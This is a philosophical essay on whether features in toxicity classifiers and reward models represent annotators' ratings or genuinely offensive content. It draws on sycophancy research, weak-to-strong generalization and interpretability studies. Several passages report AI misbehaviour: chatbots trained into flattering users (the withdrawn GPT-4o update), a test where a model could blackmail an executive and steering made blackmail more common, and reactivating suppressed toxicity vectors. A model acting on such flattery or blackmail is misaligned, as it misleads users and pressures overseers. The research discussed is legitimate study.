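In the first collection, which Sharma and colleagues used, annotators favoured agreement mostly where the user was right, so much of their apparent preference for flattery may have been a preference for correct replies. Chatbot Arena users, by contrast, favoured agreement most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. How often approval and merit differ therefore depends on whom developers ask and how. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that even comparisons in which agreement is usually appropriate could teach a model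 to associate agreement with reward in general.

They also found that training can increase sycophancy when the judge is an AI model. They trained a small language model with grading criteria based on values such as supportiveness and empathy. Criteria that emphasised a value produced inappropriate agreement 2.95 percentage points more often than criteria that played it down. They had picked values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

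They got their largest effect without any training, by putting a profile of the user just before the question. With the profile, 14 models agreed inappropriately 6.97 percentage points more often on average. An increase in sycophancy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that training has just rewarded it.

These studies support the third premise as a claim about behaviour. When people approve of replies that don't merit it, those replies tend to get high scores, and chatbots trained on the scores tend to produce similar replies, though not always. The studies provide much less evidence about what the features represent. A reward model that gives flattering replies higher scores may have no feature that tracks truth, or it may have one and give it too little weight.

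One experiment by Sharma and colleagues favours the second possibility. They added a short exchange to the start of each conversation in which the user asked for truthful answers and the chatbot agreed to give them. The Claude 2 reward model, with its weights unchanged, then selected less sycophantic replies. It must have contained some information about which replies were truthful that its ordinary scores used poorly. That information could still have been about what people would regard as truthful, since the experiment only changed the model's input.

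### Whether the difference matters often enough in training

If ratings and merit almost never diverge in the training data, training may not select between them. By the earlier figures, if one comment in 10,000 is a coded insult, a model that scores these insults 0.9 instead of 0.1 adds less than 0.0002 to its average loss, which noise can easily hide. But if one comment in 20 is a friendly remark in a dialect that most of the pool doesn't know, a model that scores these remarks 0.05 instead of 0.42 adds about 0.03, more than 150 times as much. The objection is therefore plausible for rare dogwhistles but not for common errors about dialect.

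The rarity of evaluator mistakes doesn't show that the feature represents merit, either. Friedl and colleagues' second theorem applies even when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, and it leaves open whether the feature represents merit or the ratings. A defender of the argument can add that, on Shea's theory, a feature whose function is to match the ratings represents them even if merit never diverges from them.

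### Whether annotators' errors are harder to learn

To predict ratings perfectly, a network would have to learn what annotators know, what they overlook and what they object to. Learning to detect offensiveness itself might be simpler. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* observes that a human simulator seems to need a description of how people think, and seems to do much of the computation a person would.

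However, Christiano and colleagues describe a case where simulating people is the simpler option. In their imagined world, everything consists of tiny cells on a grid, and people see only large objects. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, so its complexity grows in proportion to the number of cells. A human simulator only has to store how the objects appear to behave. This description grows more slowly, so the simulator is simpler if the objects are big enough.

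A network may not have to simulate annotators to predict how they rate offensive comments. The annotators in group A misjudge the greeting because they react to the n-word and don't know the dialect. A network that has learned to associate the word with offensiveness but hasn't learned the dialect will make the same mistake without modeling the annotators. This error is easier to learn than the right answer, but other errors are harder to copy. For example, to predict that conservative annotators will object to one post and not to another, a network has to learn something about what conservatives believe.

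A pretrained language model also starts with a great deal of information about both offensiveness and people's reactions to it, since people write insults online and others write angry replies. So we can't tell in general which is easier to learn. And if a network does learn whatever is easiest, the feature may instead track something that predicts both offensiveness and ratings, such as abusive vocabulary or contempt.

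### Functions beyond the ratings

The argument also depends on the assumption that only training on ratings can give a feature its function. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* rejects this and explains functions by what people design or use a system for. On this account, if moderators use a classifier to find comments that merit offence, the second premise is false, because the feature can have a function that training never selected it for. A defender of the argument can reply that this use only shows what we want from the feature. But the same could be said of an artificial heart valve, and one that leaks has clearly failed to perform its function.

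Selection can also continue after people have given their ratings. Users who gave a thumbs-up to flattering replies helped produce the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew because the flattery was bad for them. So approval alone didn't determine which version stayed in use. This is a form of selection for merit, unless the company's decision counts as one more human reaction. Either way, OpenAI was choosing between whole versions of a model, and that choice is too coarse to determine what a single direction inside one of them tracks.

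## The argument that the features represent offensiveness by way of annotators

The opposing argument accepts that training rewards agreement with ratings, but treats the ratings as a kind of testimony. Suppose a beginner learns to recognise birds from a friend who mistakes chiffchaffs for willow warblers, a very similar species. The beginner will make the same mistake. We would say that both of them are wrong about the chiffchaffs, not that the beginner is right about what the friend would call them. A feature trained on ratings may be in the beginner's position:

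1. Annotators respond, imperfectly, to whether comments merit offence.
2. Their ratings therefore carry information about merited offence.
3. Training on the ratings gives a feature the function of carrying that information.
4. So the feature represents merited offence, and it is mistaken where the annotators are.

If the argument works, the feature's high value for the friendly comment and its low value for the coded insult are both errors. Training rewarded these errors, just as the friend might praise the beginner for misnaming a chiffchaff.

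The argument applies only to annotators who judge the comments. The annotators who flagged the soup recipe to earn a bonus weren't responding to anything in the recipe, so their ratings contained no information about whether it merited a flag.

### Learning about things from other people

Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it, and be wrong about it, because they have read or heard about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière use this example to argue that a language model can represent things it has encountered only in text. They set two conditions for a state to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of people, and training or evolution must have selected it for carrying that information. They consider the first condition easy to meet, because a model trained on human writing is one more link in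 that chain.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also mention democracy and universities, which people learn about more through social practices than through contact with documents or buildings. These examples are closer to offensiveness than uranium is. Uranium makes a Geiger counter click regardless of what anybody believes, so people with instruments can check what others say about it. No instrument detects merited offence, so people can check one person's judgment only against somebody else's judgment or an argument. Children also learn what is offensive without an instrument, so the lack of one doesn't refute the argument, but it does make a mistake that everybody shares harder to discover.

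### Proximate and ultimate functions

The selection condition is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière call a language model's immediate job, predicting the next piece of text, its proximate function. A model can do this well while being wrong about everything except text. An ultimate function is a broader goal that the model achieves by predicting text, such as describing the world accurately.

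They give a simple example of how a model could acquire an ultimate function. Judges rank a model's replies only by how much truth and how little falsehood they contain, and developers train the model to make the higher-ranked replies more probable. Training keeps states that carry information about the world because they help produce those replies. From then on, a false reply counts as a failure even if it is fluent. The model doesn't have to be very accurate, because a state can have the function of tracking something and still often fail to do so.

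A toxicity classifier's proximate function would be to predict ratings, and its ultimate function would be to find comments that merit offence. The distinction shows only that a classifier could have both functions. The judges in the example rank replies by truth, apparently correctly, so training that selects for their approval also selects for truth. But if annotators misjudge a whole dialect, training a classifier to match their ratings does not select for finding the comments in that dialect that merit offence.

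A breeder who wants gentle dogs might keep the puppies that wag their tails most. After ten generations the dogs would wag more, but they would be gentler only to the extent that wagging is correlated with gentleness. The breeder's aim would not determine which trait was selected, and the wagging test might not either. If the puppies wagged because they had a gentle temperament, the breeder selected that temperament by way of the wagging, and a gentle dog that never wags is not a failure. If they wagged because they were excitable, the breeder selected excitability.

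Annotators may intend to judge merit, and the loss may measure agreement with their ratings, but what training selected also depends on which property of the comments a feature responded to when it helped predict the ratings. If the feature helped by detecting contempt, there is a good case that its function is to detect contempt. But if it helped by detecting swear words, the annotators' intention to judge merit doesn't give it a further function.

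### From truth to harm and offence

Coelho Mollo and Millière focus on factual accuracy because it is the clearest case. They say harmlessness, another common aim of human feedback, is "arguably world-involving" too, since avoiding harm requires sensitivity to a text's possible consequences. A chatbot that recommends mixing bleach with ammonia endangers the user even if the annotator has never heard of the gas this produces. If annotators usually penalise dangerous advice because it is dangerous, training could select features that track danger. A feature of this kind that stayed low for the bleach advice would then misrepresent it.

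The argument doesn't carry over so easily to merited offence, because merit, unlike harm, isn't an effect of a text. If nobody ever reads the coded insult, it harms no one but still merits offence. A feature could instead track whatever makes a comment merit offence, such as the writer's contempt for the people it describes. That contempt is a fact outside the text, just as the danger of the gas is. But a feature that tracks contempt may represent only contempt, not offensiveness, because some people, such as war criminals, can deserve contempt.

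The argument is easier to defend for a dispositional theorist, who takes offensiveness to be a tendency to offend people. Such a tendency, like harm, concerns a comment's effects, and annotators' reactions are a sample of those effects. On this view, the two sides would disagree only about reactions outside the pool. A feature that stays high for the friendly comment may accurately represent the first pool's reactions but not those of people in general.

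Mistakes about harm also tend to come to light because somebody gets hurt, as when a person follows the advice about bleach and ends up in hospital. But when a pool of annotators wrongly calls a greeting offensive, nothing happens to them, and the error stays in the data until somebody who knows the dialect objects.

### Deferring to other speakers

Another argument for the same conclusion depends on the language that a model shares with people. Social externalism is the view that what our concepts are about depends partly on how other people use the associated words. In a well-known example from the philosopher Tyler Burge, a patient tells a doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis affects only the joints. But to be wrong about arthritis, he must be talking about arthritis, and he is, because he uses the word as a member of a community and would accept the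 doctor's correction.

Patrick Butlin applied social externalism to chatbots in 2021. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) describes Butlin's criteria, one of which is deference to experts. If a chatbot learns that experts don't apply a concept to certain things, it must be disposed to stop applying the concept to them. It must also treat its own word and other people's as having the same reference, and its use of the concept must vary with the thing in question. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) notes that Butlin has since modified his position.

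Suppose a chatbot calls the friendly comment offensive, then withdraws the judgment when a user explains the dialect. If it reliably responds to good corrections like this, we have some reason to think that it means what English speakers mean by "offensive", and that its first answer was a mistake. We don't have this reason if the chatbot is sycophantic, because it would withdraw a correct judgment just as quickly.

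The experts can be people other than the annotators. People who speak the dialect know more about the greeting than most of the first pool does, so deference can supply a standard that the pool fails to meet. But it doesn't show that the standard is whether a remark merits offense. That depends on what English speakers mean by "offensive". If they meant only "likely to offend", the word would also mean only that when the chatbot used it.

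A small classifier can't defer to anybody. It takes in a comment and returns a number, and a user can't tell it that the number was wrong. It doesn't use the word "offensive" either. The word is a column heading in the developers' spreadsheet, and if they renamed the column "label 3", they would get exactly the same network. The developers may consult dialect speakers and retrain the classifier, but then the developers are the ones deferring. They can decide that people should read the score as a measure of offensiveness, as a manufacturer prints "pressure" on a gauge. This gives the score a public meaning but doesn't show what any feature behind it represents.

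A classifier or reward model built from a language model is an intermediate case. Earlier training may have given it a feature that helped it use the word "offensive" in sentences. If the score now depends on that feature, the feature may have kept its earlier content. Søgaard's objection to Butlin makes this more plausible. Søgaard argues that if the people who wrote the training text count as experts, ordinary language models also seem to meet the criteria, so a model could acquire the concept before anybody fine-tuned it on ratings.

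### When annotators are wrong together

Annotators who do better than guessing produce ratings that carry some information about merit. How much their combined ratings carry depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose n annotators, an odd number, judge a comment independently, and each is right with probability p. The probability that the majority is right is

P = sum over k from (n + 1)/2 to n of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

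where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k annotators from n. The Marquis de Condorcet published this reasoning in 1785, and it is now known as the jury theorem.

| Chance that each annotator is right | Majority of 9 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 98% |
| 40% | 27% | 15% |
| 10% | 0.1% | Almost never |

In the top row, annotators make unrelated mistakes, and a majority vote removes most of them. In the middle row, annotators share a misunderstanding about a certain kind of comment, so each is more likely to be wrong than right, and adding annotators makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The bottom row applies to the coded insult if one annotator in ten recognizes it.

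Annotators' average accuracy can hide the problem. Suppose that each annotator is right 75% of the time about nine comments in ten, and only 25% of the time about the rest. Overall they are right 70% of the time, as in the top row. But a majority of nine is right 86% of the time, rather than the 90% it would reach if annotators were equally accurate on every comment. As the panel grows, this figure approaches 90% but never exceeds it, because the majority becomes consistently right about the first group of comments and consistently wrong about the rest.

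A network can do much the same with only one rating per comment, because it pools what it learns from similar comments. If annotators mislabel 30% of offensive comments at random, the best score for those comments is 0.7, so a website that hides everything above 0.5 would still hide them all. If annotators label only 40% of them correctly, the best score is 0.4, and the website would hide none of them.

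So the premise that ratings track whether a comment merits offence holds only for some kinds of comment. Where annotators are right only 40% of the time, a rating of "offensive" is evidence that the comment doesn't merit offence. If half of these comments merit offence, the rating lowers the probability that this one does from 50% to 40%. For comments of this kind, tracking merit can't be what made the feature useful in training, though a defender can say that the feature still has that function and fails at it here.

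### Students that outgrow their labels

A model trained on flawed labels sometimes ends up more accurate than the labels, which would be surprising if it could only learn to copy them. The best-known experiments come from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small language models as stand-ins for fallible human supervisors. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on the results, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels. They then calculated how much of the gap between the two models the student had closed:

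gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

For example, if the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. Across 22 language tasks, including some about ethics, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supplied the labels. It recovered nearly 80% of the gap when the researchers added a term to the loss that encouraged confident predictions. However, results were particularly poor for reward models.

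Burns and colleagues suggest that a weak teacher doesn't have to teach the task, because the large model has already learned a great deal about it and the labels only need to bring that knowledge out. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) explains this by complementary knowledge, where a student at 60% can learn from a teacher at 70% and reach 75% if each has learned things the other hasn't. In the case of comments, the annotators might know what people object to, while the language model has learned what "cosmopolitan" can mean.

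Later theoretical work explains when this fails. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed simple networks and found that, when data is plentiful, a student corrects its teacher's labels early in training but can lose some of the improvement if it trains too long. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a student no more capable than its teacher. In a simple regression problem with a limited number of examples, this student cannot reproduce its teacher exactly, even if it trains until it fits its labels as well as it can instead of stopping early.

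According to theoretical results reviewed in *Trust Functions* (2026), students inherit a teacher's systematic mistakes unless the arrangement of the data lets them correct those mistakes. Roughly, a network may classify a mislabelled greeting correctly if it treats the greeting as similar to many correctly labelled ones. If annotators have mislabelled nearly all the similar greetings too, the network has too few correct labels to fix the mistake.

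These results are a problem for the view that the features represent ratings. On that view, a student makes an error when it gets a comment right that its teacher got wrong. A defender can accept this, since the student did fail to match its teacher, and more training or more labels might have removed the difference. But the student's departures from the labels tend to be improvements, and we can't explain that pattern without mentioning the property the teacher was trying to detect.

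The improvements can now be very large. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better ways to train a student on a weak model's judgments of which chat replies are better. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, the student improved by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

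The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and see how much of the gap they had recovered, so the correct answers helped to select the method alongside the weak labels. A developer who wants a model to avoid annotators' mistakes about offence has no comparable set of correct answers to check it against. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the "correct" answers came from existing collections of preferences. The experiment therefore shows that a student can predict those preferences better than the small model it learned from, but not that it can correct mistakes in the preferences themselves.

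Human errors may also be easier for a strong model to copy than a small model's errors. Burns and colleagues warn that their strong models may have had no features suited to imitating a weak model, whereas future models will probably represent human behaviour prominently. This concern already applies to offence, because language models learn from a great deal of text in which people react to insults.

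### Features formed before the ratings

When a student language model becomes more accurate than its labels, the right answers most likely come from its earlier training. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), which studies how weak labels bring out existing features in reward models, cites Burns and colleagues' finding that students could become more accurate than their labels even when the researchers kept the strong model's internal representations fixed. In the formula for a classifier's score, h then stays the same and the labels affect only w and b, so they can give more weight to an existing feature but can't create a new one.

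One method found by Wen and colleagues' agents recovered 93% of the gap and relies even more on existing features. It searches the strong model's internal states for a direction that ranks two replies the same way whichever one comes first. The search uses no labels, so it doesn't determine which end of the direction means "better". The method picks the end that agrees with most of the weak labels. The labels also help train the student later, but they contribute almost nothing to finding the direction.

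Andrew Lee and colleagues found similar evidence about toxicity in 2024. They identified vectors inside GPT-2, a language model from 2019, that pushed its output towards abusive text. They then trained the model on pairs of continuations to prefer the less toxic one. Afterwards it produced much less abuse, but the vectors had hardly changed. The model had learned to avoid activating them, and the researchers could bring the abuse back by making a few of them easier to activate.

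Ratings evidently didn't create these vectors, and preference training didn't remove them. But Lee and colleagues found them with a probe trained on comments that people had labelled toxic, so their results don't show whether the vectors match merited offence better than they match people's labels. The vectors also promote abusive wording, which is different from detecting that a comment is abusive. A model could need them, for example, to write a villain's dialogue.

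Jiachen Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that chatbots encode the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. Pushing a model's activity along the harmfulness direction tended to make the model treat harmless requests as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tended to make the model refuse without changing its judgment about harm. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests had little effect on their internal assessment of harmfulness.

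This resembles the difference between meriting offence and provoking it, but the reaction here is the chatbot's refusal, not an annotator's response. The harmfulness direction might still represent what people generally regard as harmful. The finding does show that training a model to respond differently can leave its earlier assessment mostly intact. A classifier trained to let coded insults through might therefore still contain a feature that detects them.

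Coelho Mollo and Millière give a reason why predicting text could produce features about the world. There are far more descriptions than situations, so it is more efficient for a model to track the situation than to memorise the sentences. They cite Othello-GPT, whose internal record of the board marks pieces as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move.

Coelho Mollo and Millière make this argument more tentatively than the one about human feedback, because ordinary conversation has no fixed rules like those of a board game. Contempt is still a promising candidate, because people have invented many ways to insult a group, and a model that tracks the contempt behind these insults can predict many of them at once. Merit is less promising, since tracking it may improve predictions little once a model tracks contempt and people's reactions.

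### Which history counts

If training on ratings uses a feature that already exists, the feature has two histories, which may give it different functions. Biologists think feathers first evolved for something other than flight, perhaps warmth or display, and only later helped animals fly. A wing feather's function now includes flight because selection kept it for that. Similarly, a feature that arose because it helped predict text could gain a new function when training on ratings gives it a large weight.

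Grindrod doubts that fine-tuning could determine whether a language model represents the world, because pretraining is what makes these models impressive and fine-tuning is a relatively marginal procedure at the end. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how well a system performs is a separate matter from whether its states have content. Simple organisms can have states with content, and a complicated system can produce impressive output without any. Grindrod's objection also doesn't apply to a small classifier trained from scratch on labelled tweets, because learning from the ratings is its only training.

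Søgaard raises a different objection. Suppose a model already performs perfectly, so fine-tuning leaves it unchanged. The fine-tuned model and the original are then identical, and people share copies of both online. If only the history of fine-tuning gives a model states about the world, then copies that nobody could tell apart by examining them would differ in whether they have such states, which Søgaard finds absurd.

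Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a very similar claim. They imagine a model that is only pretrained but happens to end up with exactly the same parameters as a fully trained one. On their view, any states that get their content from preference training in the fully trained model lack that content in the pretrained one.

A milder version of Søgaard's case arises whenever developers keep a language model fixed and train only the last step. One company might train that step on toxicity ratings, another might train it to predict which comments will get many replies, and both might give a large weight to the same direction. If the direction's content comes from training the last step, the direction represents different things in the two products, even though its activity for any given comment is the same in both. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has a reason to think the content comes from pretraining.

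Suppose pretraining produced a direction that represents contempt, and the annotators' ratings only gave it more weight. If the direction has a low value for the coded insult, it is mistaken, but it would have been mistaken before anybody rated a comment, so it didn't inherit the mistake from the annotators. The feature would then represent at least part of what makes remarks offensive, but not because of the annotators, which would be awkward for the argument for merited offence.

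If the content comes from the later training, we still have to decide whether the ratings selected the direction for detecting contempt or for matching what annotators say. The case of the breeder's puppies suggests looking at what the direction responds to when it helps. When annotators recognised the contempt in a comment, the direction's detecting that contempt explains why it helped. When they misread a friendly remark, a direction that reliably detected contempt would have helped only alongside a second direction that accounted for their mistake.

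Pretraining may also have produced a feature that matches neither side's description. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that the contents of models' states are "alien", because training may lead a model to categorize things differently from people. For example, a feature might track how likely a text is to start an argument online. It would be high for most insults, but also for a fair, negative review of a popular singer's album.

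## Whether a system that takes no offence can represent what merits it

The argument that features represent merited offence works only if a network can represent it at all. Sentimentalists hold that we understand the offensive through the emotion of taking offence, as we understand the funny through amusement. If they are right, a network without that emotion might represent only the usual signs of offensiveness, such as slurs and angry replies.

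A magazine editor who has never found anything funny might still detect funny cartoons, in that she picks out the right ones. She might also represent them as funny, in which case she is mistaken when she picks an unfunny one, even if it has every sign she looks for. And she might have the concept of the funny, which would let her explain why a joke works or argue that her readers are laughing at the wrong things.

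A system can detect a property without representing it. An editor who matched cartoons to past sales, for example, would detect funny ones while representing only sales. A system may also represent something without having the concept of it. A frog's detector may represent food, but few people think the frog has the concept of food.

### Whether offensive remarks share a pattern

John McDowell, whose sensibility theory explains values and sentiments together, makes an argument that bears on detecting offensiveness. He accepts that two remarks can't differ in offensiveness unless they differ in some other way, such as the words, the speaker's intention or the audience. But it doesn't follow that offensive remarks have anything else in common. Even a long list of them, each described without evaluative words, may not show why they belong together or how to continue the list. Simon Blackburn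 calls such a category "shapeless".

Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* collects examples that philosophers use to support the idea. Margaret Little observes that kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, while the pain of a spinal tap is not. She adds that we can't say what the cruel acts share without using the concept of cruelty. Simon Kirchin points out that further facts can keep reversing a verdict. Refusing to share chocolate with a child may be cruel, but kind if her teeth are at risk, and sharing may be kinder if somebody has just hurt her feelings.

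McDowell supports his view with a thought experiment, which Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, compares to an anthropologist observing a moral community with extreme detachment. If the actions that the community calls virtuous shared a non-evaluative pattern, the observer could learn to predict new cases without trying to understand why people admire them. McDowell finds this implausible. He thinks the observer must try to understand the admiration but doesn't have to share it. So even if he is right, a system that takes no offence might learn to pick out offensive remarks, provided it can make some sense of offence.

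R. M. Hare thought that a person who didn't value kindness could easily predict whom others would call kind, because new examples would have qualities very like those of the old ones. Blomberg objects that this assumes the qualities are alike in some purely descriptive way, which McDowell denies.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith have a better reply in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*. They begin with how descriptive information changes our moral judgments. We hear that someone broke a promise and think it was wrong. We learn that breaking it saved a life and change our minds, then learn that many more people died as a result and change them back. We learn a moral word from a limited number of such examples, then apply it to new ones and largely agree with other speakers. If the examples had nothing in common descriptively, we couldn't explain how we do this, so anyone who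 has learned the word must have picked up a pattern.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts describe any remark, so that there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of remark, and a learner has heard the verdicts on 100 of them. There are 2⁹²⁴ possible sets of verdicts on the other 924 kinds. If the verdicts followed no pattern, so that all these sets were equally likely, any given new kind of remark would be offensive in half of them. The learner could only guess, but people judge new remarks much better than chance.

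McDowell can agree that there is a pattern but say that only people with an evaluative outlook can see it. On this view, the jokes about a man's stammer and the coded insult share only their offensiveness. Jackson, Pettit and Smith object that a learner has only facts such as the words, the tone of voice and people's faces to go on, so any pattern the learner follows must be present in those facts. They also argue that a word applies to things because of how those things are, which suggests that the things must be alike in some way. Tsu, in *Shapelessness and predication*, rejects this second argument and thinks there is still good reason to believe that moral terms are shapeless.

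The two sides may partly be using different standards for what counts as a pattern. A rule is still a rule even if it takes a billion numbers to write down. Väyrynen notes that shapelessness is supposed to hold in principle, so showing that a pattern is too complex for language or thought doesn't establish it. But according to the shapelessness thesis, offensive things have no real similarity, and an enormous rule might group things that are no more alike than the items on a shopping list. The strongest conclusion Väyrynen has seen anyone explicitly defend is that, for all we know, values are shapeless.

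### What success on new comments shows

A toxicity classifier seems to be the kind of learner that Jackson, Pettit and Smith describe. If it does well on new comments, its weights contain a rule for sorting them that we could write out without evaluative terms. Blomberg reports that Jonathan Dancy drew nearly the opposite lesson from neural networks in 1998, arguing that they show how a natural creature could master a shapeless concept. Both sides can appeal to the same network, because it follows a rule that we can copy exactly, but the comments it flags may have no single property in common.

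Success on new comments is also measured by agreement with their labels, whereas the shapelessness thesis is about what is really offensive. A network that perfectly predicted the cruel town's labels would have found a pattern in what the townspeople object to, and that pattern would not include the jokes about the stammer.

The network is also not much like McDowell's outsider, who makes no attempt to understand why people admire the things they admire. A language model learns from novels, quarrels and apologies in which people explain what hurt them and why, and even a small classifier learns from labels that record people's evaluative responses. If such a system generalises well, McDowell can say that it has learned some of the insiders' perspective.

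A fairer test would use a network that had never seen words of praise, blame or feeling. Researchers could train it on labelled, neutral descriptions of who said what to whom. If it matched insiders on new kinds of remark, their verdicts would follow a pattern that can be learned from outside. Failure might only mean that it had too little data. For the same reason, the failures of existing classifiers on reclaimed slurs and new dogwhistles are weak evidence for McDowell.

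Even if "offensive" is shapeless, that may not be a special obstacle for a system without emotions. Väyrynen argues that many non-evaluative words are shapeless too. Philosophers have struggled to analyse even "horse" in independent terms, yet image classifiers recognise horses. The shapelessness argument may show that a system needs to learn from how people use the word "offensive", but not that it needs to take offence.

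### An electrician who can't see red

An electrician who can't tell red from green by sight could use a handheld meter that displays the name of a colour. With the meter, she sorts wires as well as anyone, so detecting colours doesn't require seeing them. She also seems to represent the colours and not just the display. If the meter fails and shows "red" for a green wire, she wrongly believes that the wire is red, and she would stop trusting the meter if her colleagues told her about the mistake.

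It is hard to say whether someone who has never seen red has the concept of it. She can still know that blood is red, that red is closer to orange than to blue, and that most people can see it. She has the concept if it is whatever lets a person reason about red things and correct mistakes about them, but she has only part of it if it includes knowing what red looks like. In Frank Jackson's thought experiment, Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Many people think she learns something when she first sees red, but it would be odd to say she had never thought about red before.

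Annotators calibrate a classifier much as people with normal colour vision calibrate the meter. There is little doubt about whose colour vision to trust. Jacobson observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that people can't sensibly hope to change their colour vision through criticism, though they can decide that it is defective and reserve judgment about certain colours. The electrician does this. But people disagree about whose sensitivity to offence is defective, so someone who never takes offence and defers to others still has to decide whom to defer to, and in the cruel town, deferring to the neighbours gives the wrong answer.

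So deferring to other people may be enough for having thoughts about offensiveness, as it is for having thoughts about red, but it isn't enough for judging whether those people are right. That takes an ability to argue about what is offensive, which might not require taking offence either. A retired magistrate too weary to take offence at anything could still ask what a speaker meant, compare the remark with others, and explain to the townspeople why their favourite joke degrades a man.

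However, the magistrate used to take offence and can remember what it was like. Bernard Williams thought an observer could anticipate how a community uses an evaluative concept without sharing its values, but only by grasping the point of the concept in imagination. Blomberg replies that nobody has clearly explained what grasping the point is, if it is neither accepting the values nor just having a good description. Without an explanation, we can't say whether a network that argues well about offence has grasped the point.

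### Classifying and endorsing

Calling a remark offensive may partly endorse taking offence at it, whereas the electrician recommends nothing when she calls a wire red. If so, a state that only sorts remarks lacks part of the judgment that a remark is offensive. A visitor to the cruel town could sort remarks this way, calling them "offensive" in the townspeople's sense without agreeing. Hare called this an inverted-commas use of a word.

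Slurs are a useful comparison because using one also does more than classify a person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* describes Mark Richard's view that an antisemite who uses a slur for a Jewish person may classify that person correctly, but represents them as despicable for being Jewish. A computer could learn whom antisemites apply the slur to without representing anybody as despicable. Likewise, a classifier could learn which comments people call offensive without representing any of them as meriting offence.

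A feature may not need to endorse anything to represent a comment as meriting offence. A person can wonder whether a comment is offensive without endorsing offence at it. Endorsement seems to belong to the whole judgment, not to the representation of merit inside it. A feature might supply that representation, while the endorsement comes from another part of the system or from the moderator who reads the score.

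Expressivists can't so easily separate judging that something merits offence from having an attitude towards it. For Gibbard, to think that offence is warranted is to accept norms that permit it, so a system can think this only if it accepts such norms. We would expect a system that accepts norms to apply them consistently, act on them and appeal to them in disagreements. A classifier that returns a number does little of this. A chatbot that refuses to write a cruel joke, explains its refusal and sticks to the explanation when a user flatters it does more, though it might only be imitating people who accept the norms.

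### Explaining the value and detecting it

Sentimentalism is a theory of what values are, and doesn't directly imply anything about what a detector has to feel. According to Jacobson, sentimentalists deny that emotions are merely ways of finding out about values that exist independently of them. This implies that we can't explain what offensiveness is without mentioning offence, but not that only someone who takes offence can find out what is offensive. Similarly, we can't explain what it is for a smell to be nauseating without mentioning nausea, but a chemist with no sense of smell could discover which compounds nauseate people.

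The chemist can check her results by watching people, but watching people reveals only what offends them, not what merits offence. A system that detects what merits offence therefore needs another way to tell whether offence fits. Offence usually fits a remark because of something about the remark, such as the contempt it expresses or the norm it breaks, rather than because of how the detector feels. Emotions may help people notice these things, but they can also mislead, as when an angry reader finds an insult in a polite correction.

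This reply works for detection, but it may not be enough for representation. If offensiveness can be explained only in terms of the emotion of offence, a state that tracks contempt represents only contempt unless it is also connected with offence. That connection might be a representation of the emotion, which a system could have without feeling offended.

Jacobson remarks that if we were rational but solitary wolves, we would have no use for other wolves' friendship and no reason to admire their loyalty. Similarly, a representation of offence would not help a network that processed only weather data, but it can help a language model predict text, because people who take offence write different things from people who don't.

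### Emotion representations in language models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 look for representations of emotions inside language models. In one of the most detailed, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, examined Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began with 171 words for emotions, including "offended", "insulted" and "indignant". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that way, under instructions never to use the word or a direct synonym. The researchers then recorded the model's internal activity on the stories and calculated a direction for each emotion:

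vector for "offended" = average activity on the "offended" stories − average activity across all the emotions

They also removed from each vector the main directions along which the model's activity varies on emotionally neutral text. The strength of an emotion's representation at any point is how far the model's activity lies along that emotion's vector.

The vectors respond to more than vocabulary. In one prompt, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user sounded just as cheerful.

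The vectors also affect what the model does. The researchers had it choose between pairs of activities and turned the choices into ratings. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. They then steered the model by adding activity along a vector while it ran. Steering with "hostile" as the model read about certain activities lowered their ratings by 303 points on average, and "blissful" raised them by 212. In a test where an earlier version of the model could blackmail an executive, steering with "desperate" made blackmail more common and steering with "calm" made it less common.

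Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the vectors as representing emotion concepts, which the model mostly learned by predicting human writing. The same vectors apply to the chatbot, the user and characters in a story. They track the emotion relevant to the upcoming text rather than a lasting mood. In dialogues, the model uses one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and a nearly unrelated set for the other person's. The researchers don't conclude that the model feels emotions.

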